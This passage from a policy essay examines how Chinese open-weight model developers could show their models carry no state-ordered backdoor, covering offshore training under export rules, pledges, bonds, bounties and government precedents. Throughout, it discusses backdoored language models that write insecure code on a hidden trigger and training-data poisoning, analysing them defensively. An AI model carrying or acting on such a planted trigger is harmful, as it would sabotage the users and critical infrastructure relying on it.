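Large training runs often use 16-bit numbers. Dividing 12 million by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips rarely work at their peak speed for long, and at 40% of it they would do about 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second. A Chinese developer that stayed just within the limit would need the following times:

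| Training run | Approximate FLOP | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 1 × 10^24 | 39 days |
| Apertus 70B | 6 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| The largest Chinese models so far | 2 × 10^25 | 2 years |
| A model at the threshold in China's draft export controls | 1 × 10^26 | 11 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times, but a year is still too long for a model competing with rivals released every few months. WilmerHale's account also suggests that BIS counts all the covered companies at one site together. If so, Moonshot could use up the allowance DeepSeek wanted.

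Later training fits much more easily. DeepSeek spent $294,000 turning its base model into R1. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 147,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on 750 chips. A developer could therefore carry out this stage under a trusted host without a licence. This would help against a backdoor planted during that stage, but buyers would still have to trust the base model.

For anything larger, the host or its supplier has to apply to BIS, which reviews applications case by case. The only notable exception WilmerHale describes is for systems that only recommend products or content. There is no exception for training that a trusted host monitors, and the law firms' summaries don't mention any proposal for one. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so a developer or host could still suggest this exception.

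A host could also offer monitoring when applying for a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allowed case-by-case approval of some less powerful chips for China, asked for customer screening and chip testing. Those conditions concern who gets the chips and what the chips can do. Requiring a host to log the training run and keep checkpoints would be new, and BIS may see little reason to accept it. The rule is meant to limit China's computing power, so BIS would still want to prevent a Chinese developer from training a model on 10,000 rented chips, even if the model were trustworthy.

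The rule may not last in its present form. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had backed a bill that would give it power over remote access. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January but the Senate has not voted on it. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law lets BIS impose every part of the rule.

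The National Law Review article concludes that the rule does not cover computing rented in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. An American buyer would probably trust a host in Texas more than one in Thailand, and American courts could obtain its records directly. Other laws could still restrict the arrangement, and an American host might refuse a Chinese customer for political reasons. The developer would also depend on American goodwill to finish a training run. Brundage notes that it is hard for a country to prove that it will keep a promise of long-term access to computing.

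### When honest developers and evaders do the same thing

American officials already see training abroad as a way for Chinese companies to use banned chips, rather than a way to reassure customers. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had bought servers containing Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he called this a breach of export rules, and that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. The administration also threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*.

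Kratsios made two allegations that are legally different. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), a Chinese company that bought GB300 servers through a Thai subsidiary would have needed a licence, because the requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered, regardless of where the chips go. Renting time on a Thai company's servers was much less clearly forbidden in July. It was also unclear how many of the chips the government thought Moonshot had, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

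More reports about Moonshot followed in November. According to a CNBC story relayed by Infobae, four unnamed sources said the company had tried to rent Nvidia's latest chips in Europe, in groups of 8,000 or more. A cluster of 8,000 B200s has 24 times the TPP that the new rule allows without a licence, and could finish a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in about a month. But two of the sources said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to serve its model to users, and none knew of a completed deal. In another case, Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Moonshot disputed documents that appeared to show it renting 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China.

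Some hosts are under suspicion as well. The United States is conducting a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore and Malaysia are investigating too. The new rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to both countries, and to Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

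A company that evades chip controls may want faster chips so that it can sell a better model that is free of sabotage. Honest developers and saboteurs both have this reason to train abroad, so a buyer learns almost nothing about sabotage from seeing a developer do it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 Chinese developers are saboteurs, and that 80% of both the saboteurs and the honest developers would rent computing power abroad to get better chips. Then 72 honest developers and eight saboteurs would train abroad, and saboteurs would make up 10% of that group, the same share as among all 100 developers. The share could rise if American accusations deterred honest developers who could lose American customers but not saboteurs with state backing.

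Paying more for foreign computing is not a credible signal either, because an honest developer and a saboteur would both pay extra for chips they badly wanted. One of CNBC's sources said that Moonshot had discussed paying 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because hosts and their lenders feared a future ban.

A developer also could not easily avoid suspicion by renting only chips that it may legally buy. The United States now allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, but Beijing has blocked them at the border to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. A Chinese developer that rented H200s abroad would therefore still be using chips it could not get at home.

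The developer has to do something that a company looking only for chips would avoid. It could name the host in advance, apply openly for a licence, and let the host keep the data, checkpoints and logs for an independent auditor. If half of the honest developers in the example accepted these terms but only one of the ten saboteurs did, the group that accepted would contain 45 honest developers and one saboteur. The records alone would have cut the share of saboteurs from 10% to about 2%.

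Openness carries a legal risk, though. BIS now claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Still, a developer that trained a model in Malaysia in 2025, believing the arrangement was legal, might give investigators evidence against its host by publishing detailed records of the run.

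### Having a foreign partner do the training

A Chinese developer could instead give its method to a company in another country, such as Japan, which would gather the data, run the training and release the model. The partner's engineers could notice an odd instruction and refuse to follow it, and Japanese law would protect them if they did. This is a stronger signal than renting because the people operating the machines would not work for the developer.

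Training in another country works only if the partner there understands what it is running. If the Chinese developer supplied a finished corpus and a program that the partner only had to start, the partner would do little more than host the training. An independent partner would choose most of the data itself, which would leave a saboteur with far fewer places to hide anything. But the developer would have to share much of its know-how, and Announcement 48 might require a licence for that.

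American law also complicates this option. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule on rented chips also covers customers outside China that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. The Japanese company could probably avoid this rule by using a published Chinese method to train a model only for itself. Buyers might well trust that Japanese model, but it would give them no more reason to trust the next model from Beijing.

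### Moving the company

Renting and partnerships leave the developer's managers in China, where the government can pressure them. A developer could try to escape that pressure by moving its headquarters, staff and computers to another country.

Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), tried something like this. It moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy it. China's Ministry of Commerce reviewed the deal, which was then reversed as a result of a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. According to ChinaTalk, Announcement 48 would write this outcome into export law. Giving a foreign company control of listed Chinese technology would require an export licence, even if the technology's owner had first moved its registration abroad.

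Moving to Singapore therefore did not free Manus from the Chinese state. Beijing was able to undo Manus's agreement with one of the largest companies in the United States. This is only one case, and it concerned a public sale. It is not evidence that China has secretly ordered a developer to plant a backdoor, which would be a different use of power. But whatever made Manus comply with the review might also make a relocated developer comply with a secret order.

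Moving can still help if it reduces the punishment the government can threaten. In the earlier example, a developer facing a 32% chance of exposure would plant a backdoor only if the punishment for refusing exceeded 352. If moving its staff and assets abroad cut that punishment from 600 to 300, the developer would refuse. An American buyer could easily see that a developer had moved to Singapore, but would have trouble checking how much pressure remained, because that might depend on where the founders' parents live or who holds shares through a family trust.

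The United States, too, may keep treating a relocated company as Chinese. BIS expects chip suppliers to check whether a data centre's customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners, because it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A developer that left Beijing for Singapore but kept its Chinese investors could need China's permission to sell itself and still face American questions when it tried to rent chips.

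## Pledges, warranties and money at stake

A developer that stays in China can still try to tie its hands, as described earlier, by promising that its models contain no sabotage and arranging to lose money or customers if the promise proves false. This works by raising L, the loss on exposure. The public promises that Chinese developers have made so far concern dangers other than sabotage.

### What Chinese developers have promised

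On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it would withhold the weights of its strongest models. It covers four risks, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones separately for each risk:

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
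|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, protective measures, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | All of this, and a documented safety margin |

These rules deal with what users might do with a model, or what it might do on its own. Even loss of control, the risk that sounds closest to sabotage, doesn't cover backdoors, because a model with a backdoor is doing what its developer trained it to do. Such a model could be in the lowest tier for all four risks and still write insecure code for one turbine manufacturer. DeepSeek does promise to check where its training data comes from and to protect its weights from unauthorised access. These measures could stop an outsider from planting a backdoor, but they wouldn't stop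 DeepSeek's own management.

Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether DeepSeek kept to the policy. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's own teams, though it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek needs to document the safety margin for the top tier only internally. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always honour such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The document was gone from DeepSeek's website a day after publication, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The reason is not public, and others had saved copies.

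Z.ai planned a bigger sacrifice in August. It would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for up to two weeks while it limited the model's usefulness for attacks. Inc. Russia describes this as the first time a Chinese developer had given safety as the reason for a delay. Z.ai also offered free security audits of other people's software. The audits may well be useful, but a saboteur would also have reason to offer them, because they would let it look for weaknesses in its targets' code.

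International commitments have the same focus. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to set limits for severe risks and not to deploy a model that exceeded them. They also promised to guard unreleased weights against insiders, mainly to prevent theft. China's own AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers the misuse of AI for weapons, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that it isn't binding.

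A pledge about sabotage would need quite different contents:

- the exact files it covers, identified by their digital fingerprints
- a statement that nobody at the company trained or edited them to harm particular users or to react to a hidden trigger
- a test for a breach that a stranger could run, such as finding a phrase that at least doubles the rate of severe flaws in otherwise identical coding tasks
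- a duty to stop releasing models if a government orders sabotage
- an arbitrator outside the developer's country, and the sum the developer would have to pay

There are partial precedents outside AI. Huawei offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments in 2019, and a German law of 2021 required makers of certain critical components to declare how they ensured the components could not be used for sabotage or espionage. A saboteur could sign either kind of document, so a pledge adds little unless the signer would lose something by breaking it.

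### What recourse a buyer has now

DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, which provides the software "as is", with no warranty of any kind, and excludes all liability for damages. Many Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which also excludes liability except where the law requires it, such as for deliberate acts.

That exception could matter, because many legal systems do not let people disclaim liability in advance for deliberate harm. German law forbids it, and China's Civil Code voids a contract term that excuses deliberate damage to the other party's property. A buyer of a sabotaged model might therefore have a case despite the licence, but would have to prove that the backdoor exists, that the developer planted it on purpose and that it caused the loss. If the flaw was an accident, the buyer would probably get nothing.

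The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier to prove. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption may or may not cover DeepSeek, but an electricity grid operator could not use the directive to recover its own losses either way.

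ConductAtlas' *Licensee Assumes All Redistribution Risk*, an automated summary of DeepSeek's open-source licence, lists a clause under which companies that pass the model on to others may carry extra risk. According to Just Security, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses Kimi K3 commercially. This requirement protects Moonshot's income, but it also gives a large American host a chance to demand a warranty against sabotage. The host could then offer its own warranty to customers, who might otherwise never see what it had agreed with Moonshot.

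As of early December 2026, no developer, Chinese or American, appears to have publicly offered a warranty, indemnity or bond against sabotage of its own model. The closest offers come from companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their AI products write. Copyright claims are much easier to cover, since a customer knows when it has been sued.

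### What a bond could achieve

A warranty entitles the buyer to damages if a stated fact is false, and an indemnity is a promise to repay certain losses. Either promise is worth only what the buyer can collect. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments since 2017, but they may refuse if they think a judgment would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. A bond avoids this problem because the developer deposits the money in advance, for example with a bank in Singapore.

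A developer without much cash could build a bond from its foreign income. Suppose American hosts owed Moonshot $100 million a year for using K3 and withheld 20% of each payment for five years. They would then hold $100 million, which Moonshot would lose if somebody found a backdoor.

In the earlier model of separation, exposure cost a developer 1,000, and sabotage was worth an extra 400 in the main example and 10,000 in the more worrying one. A bond adds to the loss on exposure:

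| Bond | Saboteurs the check must expose if sabotage is worth 400 | If sabotage is worth 10,000 | Honest developers the check may condemn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 91% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 83% | 3.8% |
| 5,000 | 7.4% | 63% | 1.3% |
| 20,000 | 2.2% | 32% | 0.4% |

With a bond of 5,000, even a fairly poor check would deter the first kind of saboteur. Deterring the second kind takes an enormous bond or a very good check. An honest developer would eventually get its money back, but if the locked-up money earned 1% a year less than it could elsewhere, a bond of 20,000 would cost the developer 200 in the first year, twice the 100 it gains from being trusted.

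### What defeats a bond

The table's weakest assumption may be that whoever exposes a saboteur can also make it forfeit the bond. Suppose an investigator has a 50% chance of finding a backdoor and then a 20% chance of proving that the developer planted it deliberately. If forfeiting a bond of 5,000 required proof of intent, a saboteur would lose only 500 on average, compared with 2,500 if finding the backdoor were enough.

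The developer could agree to pay for any trigger that outsiders can reproduce, whatever its cause. Open weights suit this arrangement because both sides can run the same file. But honest developers would have to pay for accidents. Under the test suggested above, the developer would pay if severe flaws at least doubled. DeepSeek would have owed nothing for the 43% increase that CrowdStrike found, but Alibaba might have lost its bond over the 130% increase that Booz Allen found in Qwen3-Coder, without any evidence of intent. A fraudster could also put a few hundred poisoned pages on the web, wait for a developer to train on them, and claim to have discovered a backdoor. A small payment for any reproducible trigger and a much larger one for proven intent would reduce these problems, though developers would rarely have to make the larger payment.

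The possible damage is also far larger than any bond a developer is likely to post. The blackout of August 2003 cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. DeepSeek's reported income for the first seven months of 2026, about $71 million, would cover less than 2% of the lower figure. Economists call a company "judgment proof" when it cannot pay for the harm it does, and the threat of damages beyond what it owns does not deter such a company.

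A bond makes it harder for a government to coerce a developer. In the earlier example, a government had to threaten an honest developer with a punishment above 352 to make it plant a backdoor. A bond of 5,000 would raise that figure to 1,952. But the government could promise to reimburse the developer for the bond, which would bring the figure back to 352. Only a bond posted by the Chinese government would avoid this, and a government that valued the sabotage highly enough would forfeit it.

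### Why insurers are an awkward substitute

Ordinary liability insurance could weaken the signal, because a developer whose insurer paid for the harm from a backdoor would lose less if the backdoor were discovered, though insurers rarely cover harm that a policyholder causes on purpose. A surety, a company that guarantees someone else's obligation, would work better. It pays the injured buyer and then tries to recover the money from the developer, so it has good reason to inspect the developer first.

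A buyer could insure itself instead, but insurers are wary of covering attacks by states. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from the 2017 NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia. Its insurers argued that their war exclusions applied, and the last of them settled only in 2024. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A grid operator that fears a backdoor ordered by Beijing would therefore struggle to insure against the worst outcome.

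No insurer seems to offer cheap cover against sabotage in a named Chinese model. Such an offer would be a fairly strong signal, because the insurer would lose its own money if it had misjudged the developer.

### Reputation as a bond

Even without a formal bond, a developer that breaks its promises can lose future business. In 1981 the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler used this idea to explain why sellers often keep promises that no court enforces. Suppose buyers pay a trusted seller enough that it earns 20 a year more than it could elsewhere. At an interest rate of 10%, that extra income is worth 200 today. If cheating would bring the seller a one-time gain of 150 but drive away all its customers, it does better to stay honest.

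The argument holds only if the seller charges more than its costs, since a seller that makes no profit on its customers has nothing to lose when they leave. This is a problem for developers that give their weights away. DeepSeek is reportedly losing money, so its reputation is valuable mainly for the profits that it and its investors expect later. An American buyer that wants DeepSeek to fear losing the buyer's trust might therefore prefer that DeepSeek earn a good profit in the United States.

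Customers also have to find out that the seller cheated. If they had only a 50% chance of ever noticing a backdoor, and noticing took ten years, a saboteur's expected loss would fall from 200 to about 39 in today's money, so it would cheat for a gain of 150.

Reputation gives the least protection against a backdoor saved for a war. Sanctions would probably end Chinese sales to America as soon as fighting began, so a saboteur that waited until then would have almost no American business left to lose. But if somebody exposed small-scale sabotage in peacetime, customers might leave Alibaba and Moonshot as well as the guilty company, and the Chinese government would have damaged an industry it wants to promote. That gives Beijing a reason not to order such sabotage, even if it could compensate one developer, but it would care less about the damage if it expected a war soon.

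### Paying people who find the truth

Rewards for reporting false claims can make exposure more likely as well as more expensive for the developer. Brundage proposes a global scheme to reward people who report false claims that an AI is harmless, for example when a lab deceives auditors about which model it is showing them. He cites as a precedent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. In 2023 the SEC awarded one person nearly $279 million.

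Rewards for reporting sabotage threaten a saboteur most when many people know about it. If ten employees knew about a backdoor and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With two employees it is about 10%, so a careful saboteur would tell very few people. A Chinese employee might also face prison, and a reward paid abroad does little for relatives at home. Brundage warns that a scheme must not put whistleblowers at great risk, encourage them to leak trade secrets, or tempt them to cause the misconduct they report.

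The SEC can pay large rewards because it collects large penalties. Collecting a penalty from a company in Hangzhou would be harder, so the money for rewards would have to come from the developer's bond or from a government. The US State Department already offers up to $10 million for information about people who carry out cyberattacks on American critical infrastructure for a foreign government. This offer might cover information about someone who used a backdoor against a power grid, but it was not designed for AI models.

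A developer could also offer a reward to anyone who finds a backdoor in its published weights. An honest developer would expect to pay only for accidental backdoors and those that outsiders had planted by poisoning its training data, whereas a saboteur would be paying strangers to find the backdoor it had hidden. Unlike an audit, the offer would not require buyers to trust one auditor, and the developer could not suppress a finding if an independent body held the money and ran the tests. The reward would have to be large, though, because a criminal or an intelligence agency might pay more for a working trigger.

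No developer appears to have offered a reward specifically for finding a backdoor that it might have planted itself, but companies and researchers have tried parts of this idea. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, which faced similar distrust of its origin, raised its top reward for serious flaws in its products to $100,000 in March 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid people who got around their models' safeguards. In a 2024 contest, researchers hid triggers in five language models and invited others to find them. The contestants knew that each model had a trigger, which gave them a considerable advantage over someone searching Kimi K3.

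If Moonshot made such an offer and nobody claimed the money for a year, buyers would learn something about K3, but how much would depend on how many skilled people had searched. A reward of $1,000 would attract hardly anyone. Even $10 million might not attract enough effort if the best searchers thought the model was probably clean, because they would expect to earn nothing. Moonshot could pay some searchers for their time whether or not they found a trigger, and let them publish their methods and results.

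## How governments have answered such signals

Moonshot could offer an audit, a bond and a reward for finding backdoors, and still lose its American customers if the US government told them not to use Chinese models. No AI developer has tested how officials would respond to such an offer. But Huawei, Kaspersky, TikTok and DJI tried to reassure British or American officials who distrusted their origin, and Chinese companies listed in New York faced a demand to open their auditors' files. Only the dispute over auditors ended with officials accepting the access they were offered.

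### Huawei opens its code to British inspectors

Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened an evaluation centre in the English town of Banbury in 2010. It paid for the centre and employed the staff, who held British security clearances and could read the source code of equipment that British operators used. From 2014, a board led by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, reported each year on how well the centre was working.

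The board's March 2019 report was damaging to Huawei. Over the previous year, the centre had told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. The inspectors also could not be sure they were reading the right code, because Huawei's build process was too disorderly for them to reliably build each product from its source and confirm that the result matched the software in British networks.

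The officials blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. They said they could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software, which the board called a proposed budget for as yet unspecified activities.

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of new networks. Britain's cyber security agency had warned that Chinese law could force the company to harm the country, but thought operators could contain the danger by limiting Huawei's role. In July the government reversed course, telling operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and giving them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. New American sanctions had cut Huawei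 off from its usual chips, and the agency doubted it could vouch for equipment built with replacements.

The centre probably helped Huawei stay in British networks for a decade. It was also a real check, since the inspectors reported embarrassing findings even though Huawei paid them. But the final decision was based on sanctions, which inspection could not have prevented.

### Kaspersky offers outside checks of its updates

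Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, began a transparency programme in October 2017, a month after the US government told civilian agencies to remove its products. It opened centres where governments and business customers could read its source code, moved the processing of many foreign customers' data to Switzerland, and hired outside auditors. It later said the programme cost about $8 million.

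When the Commerce Department began to consider a wider ban, Kaspersky offered additional checks. Kaspersky's *A shield of trust* describes a plan for outside reviewers to regularly check the data the software collected, the updates the company sent out and the code its engineers wrote.

The Commerce Department rejected Kaspersky's proposals in June 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) explains that the company's founder lives in Russia and that the company did not dispute its duty to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer, and an update could put malware there. According to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024), Kaspersky could also do harm without planting malware, by telling Russian hackers about the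 devices its software runs on or by withholding updates that customers need.

Two of Kaspersky's proposals would have changed its American operations and staff. The department answered that employees in Russia would still have access to customers' systems. It also gave little weight to Kaspersky's rules on handling data, because the company's leaders could change them at will.

Kaspersky (2024) complained that the department had relied on geopolitics and "theoretical concerns" rather than a thorough evaluation of its products. The department's published reasons do focus on what Russia could make the company do. But an evaluation that found no problems in May would not have covered an update in June. Antivirus companies send out updates many times a day, and reviewers would have had to catch a malicious one before customers installed it.

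The department put its detailed answer to the proposals in an appendix that it kept confidential to protect business information, so another company can't easily learn from this case what would have been enough.

### TikTok spends $2 billion on Project Texas

TikTok made the most expensive offer. Under Project Texas, announced in 2022, the Chinese-owned video app set up an American subsidiary to manage American users' data, stored the data with the American company Oracle, and let Oracle inspect its source code. A draft agreement from August 2022 would also have allowed the US government to shut the app down in America after certain breaches. TikTok later told the courts it had spent more than $2 billion on the project.

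Officials never signed the agreement, and in April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its parent company, ByteDance, sold it. A federal appeals court upheld the law that December. The government had argued that some American data would still reach China under the agreement and that it lacked the resources to catch violations. TikTok's source code had about two billion lines, and Oracle had estimated that reviewing it would take three years, during which ByteDance would keep changing it.

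In January 2025, the Supreme Court also upheld the law, mainly because of the data TikTok collected. The justices wrote that even if China had not yet used ByteDance to get this data, the government could reasonably conclude that it might.

In the earlier model of separation, the power to shut TikTok down raised L, the loss on exposure. But officials thought p, the chance of exposure, was low, so the threat of a shutdown did not reassure them. They eventually accepted a change of ownership. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the American app, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%. Oracle still checks the app's security, so the new arrangement keeps much of Project Texas but removes ByteDance from control.

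### DJI asks for an audit

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's small drones, hired American consultants to test whether its products sent data to China. The first, Kivu Consulting, reported in 2018 that users could choose whether to share their flight logs, photos and videos. DJI also developed a version for government customers that kept data on the drone. The audits cost less than Project Texas, and officials did not have to take them into account.

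A Pentagon analysis made public in 2021 found no malicious code in two of DJI's government drone models and recommended them for use. The Pentagon called the analysis inaccurate and uncoordinated, and said DJI's products still posed a potential threat.

Congress then passed a law in December 2024 that gave the national security agencies one year to decide whether DJI's drones were an unacceptable risk, which looked like an opportunity for DJI. If no agency reached a decision, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, would have to put DJI on a list of companies whose new products it cannot approve. In March 2025 DJI wrote to five agencies asking them to start an audit, but none announced one. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all new foreign-made drones to the list, after other parts of the government had judged them a security risk. People could still buy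 and fly models that the FCC had already approved.

Grossman's theory of disclosure assumes that a buyer will examine what a seller discloses. Under the rule DJI faced, the company would fail if nobody examined it, so even an honest company with perfect records would have failed.

### American inspectors get to see Chinese audits

American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For years China kept the board's inspectors out, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law to end trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row, which put roughly 200 Chinese companies at risk.

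In August 2022 two Chinese authorities agreed with the PCAOB that its inspectors could choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete working papers and question staff. Two weeks earlier, five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost of staying, but the Chinese government may also have wanted to keep their files from foreign inspectors.

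More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining eight audits by two firms. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access, which ended the threat of delisting. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. The companies kept their listings anyway, because the law required only that inspectors have access.

Several things made agreement easier. Congress had stated exactly what it required and set a deadline. The Chinese government wanted its companies to keep raising money in New York, and it could grant the access itself. An auditor can miss a fraud, but American officials were not worried that Beijing would use company accounts for sabotage, such as causing a blackout.

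### The supplier that cannot refuse

Officials held that a hostile state could compel Kaspersky or TikTok even if the company itself was honest, as with the developer under orders discussed earlier. The Commerce Department indicated that Kaspersky would have had to cut its American business off from its foreign operations to meet this objection, and Congress wanted ByteDance to give up control of TikTok.

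The same argument can be made against any Chinese AI developer. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, cites China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and 2023 rules that give the authorities access to AI models' training data and parameters. He concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request from the Communist Party.

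Huawei disputed this reading of the intelligence law. A Chinese law firm that it hired argued that the law does not let the state order a company to plant backdoors. But that argument would protect a company only if a court were willing to rule against the security services, and American officials do not believe that a Chinese court would.

### Why a downloaded model is different

Kaspersky's software receives new instructions from the company every day, while a downloaded model stays the same. Several of the objections to Kaspersky therefore apply much less to an open-weight model:

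| Objection to Kaspersky | Does it apply to a downloaded model? |
|---|---|
| An update could carry malware | Only if the user installs a new version |
| The company could hold back updates | Much less, since the old version keeps working |
| The software sends data abroad | Not if the host blocks outgoing connections |
| Staff know of weaknesses that spies could use | Yes, though anyone can search the weights for them |
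| Other companies build the software into their products | Yes, as Rakuten did with DeepSeek V3 |

The timing of a government order also matters. If Russia had given Kaspersky an order in 2024, the company could have obeyed by changing software a customer had installed years earlier. But a state that wanted to sabotage K3's users had to act before the model's release, when it could not know exactly who they would be.

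For a particular file, then, the objection that China could compel Moonshot becomes a claim that China may already have done so. That claim is hard to test, but it concerns a past event rather than what Beijing might order in the future.

One reply is that users do not keep the same file for long. Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro just over three months later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new version has an independent 1% chance of containing a backdoor and that a company adopts three versions a year. After five years, the chance that it has used at least one version with a backdoor is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%.

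A careful user can reduce this risk by waiting until others have examined a new version. Antivirus customers cannot wait, because their software has to recognise new viruses. The Kaspersky ban required updates to stop on 29 September 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*, and existing copies became less useful each week after that. A two-year-old language model still works as it did when it was new, although competitors may have something much better.

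Waiting does not help if the developer stops publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, probably for commercial reasons, then resumed publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8. A customer that had switched from downloaded weights to Alibaba's service would have been in the same position as a Kaspersky customer again.

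The other reply is that one planted flaw may be enough to cause harm, and that the harm can continue after the file is deleted. A power company could delete a model after a month and still be running insecure code that the model wrote. The difference between software and a fixed file should therefore reassure the shop in the earlier example more than the power company.

### The order against DeepSeek

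On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a developer of open-weight models, and to remove the ones they have. The order also covers products that other companies have built on DeepSeek's models. It does not bind private companies or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

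Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the reasons for the order. Most concern DeepSeek's app and online service: the servers are in China, Chinese law gives the state wide access to company systems, and employees might type sensitive information into a prompt. These concerns would not apply if an agency ran the weights on its own isolated computers. One sentence does apply to the weights: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." Bot Mutiny reports evidence cited for other claims, such as a security firm's study of DeepSeek's iPhone app, but none for malware in the weights.

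A supplier normally has 30 days to respond to the unpublished recommendation behind a FASCSA order and 60 days to appeal to a federal court, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The first order, in September 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss company, so a European headquarters does not guarantee acceptance.

Only an agency can ask for an exception, and it must explain why it needs the product and how it would reduce the risk. Requests were due within 60 days of the order's issue. If that period began on 24 July, the date on the order, it ended four weeks before the public could read the order. DHS will review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

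The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued similar orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that neither explains why. This makes it hard for DeepSeek to address the concerns behind the orders.

At least one government treats the service differently from the weights. When the Czech cyber security agency warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025, it exempted open models that users run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

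### Proposals to test, restrict or disclose

The United States has no test that a Chinese open-weight model could pass to win official approval. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing of the most advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that companies would give the government 30 days of early access, and that the order explicitly rules out making a licence or advance clearance compulsory.

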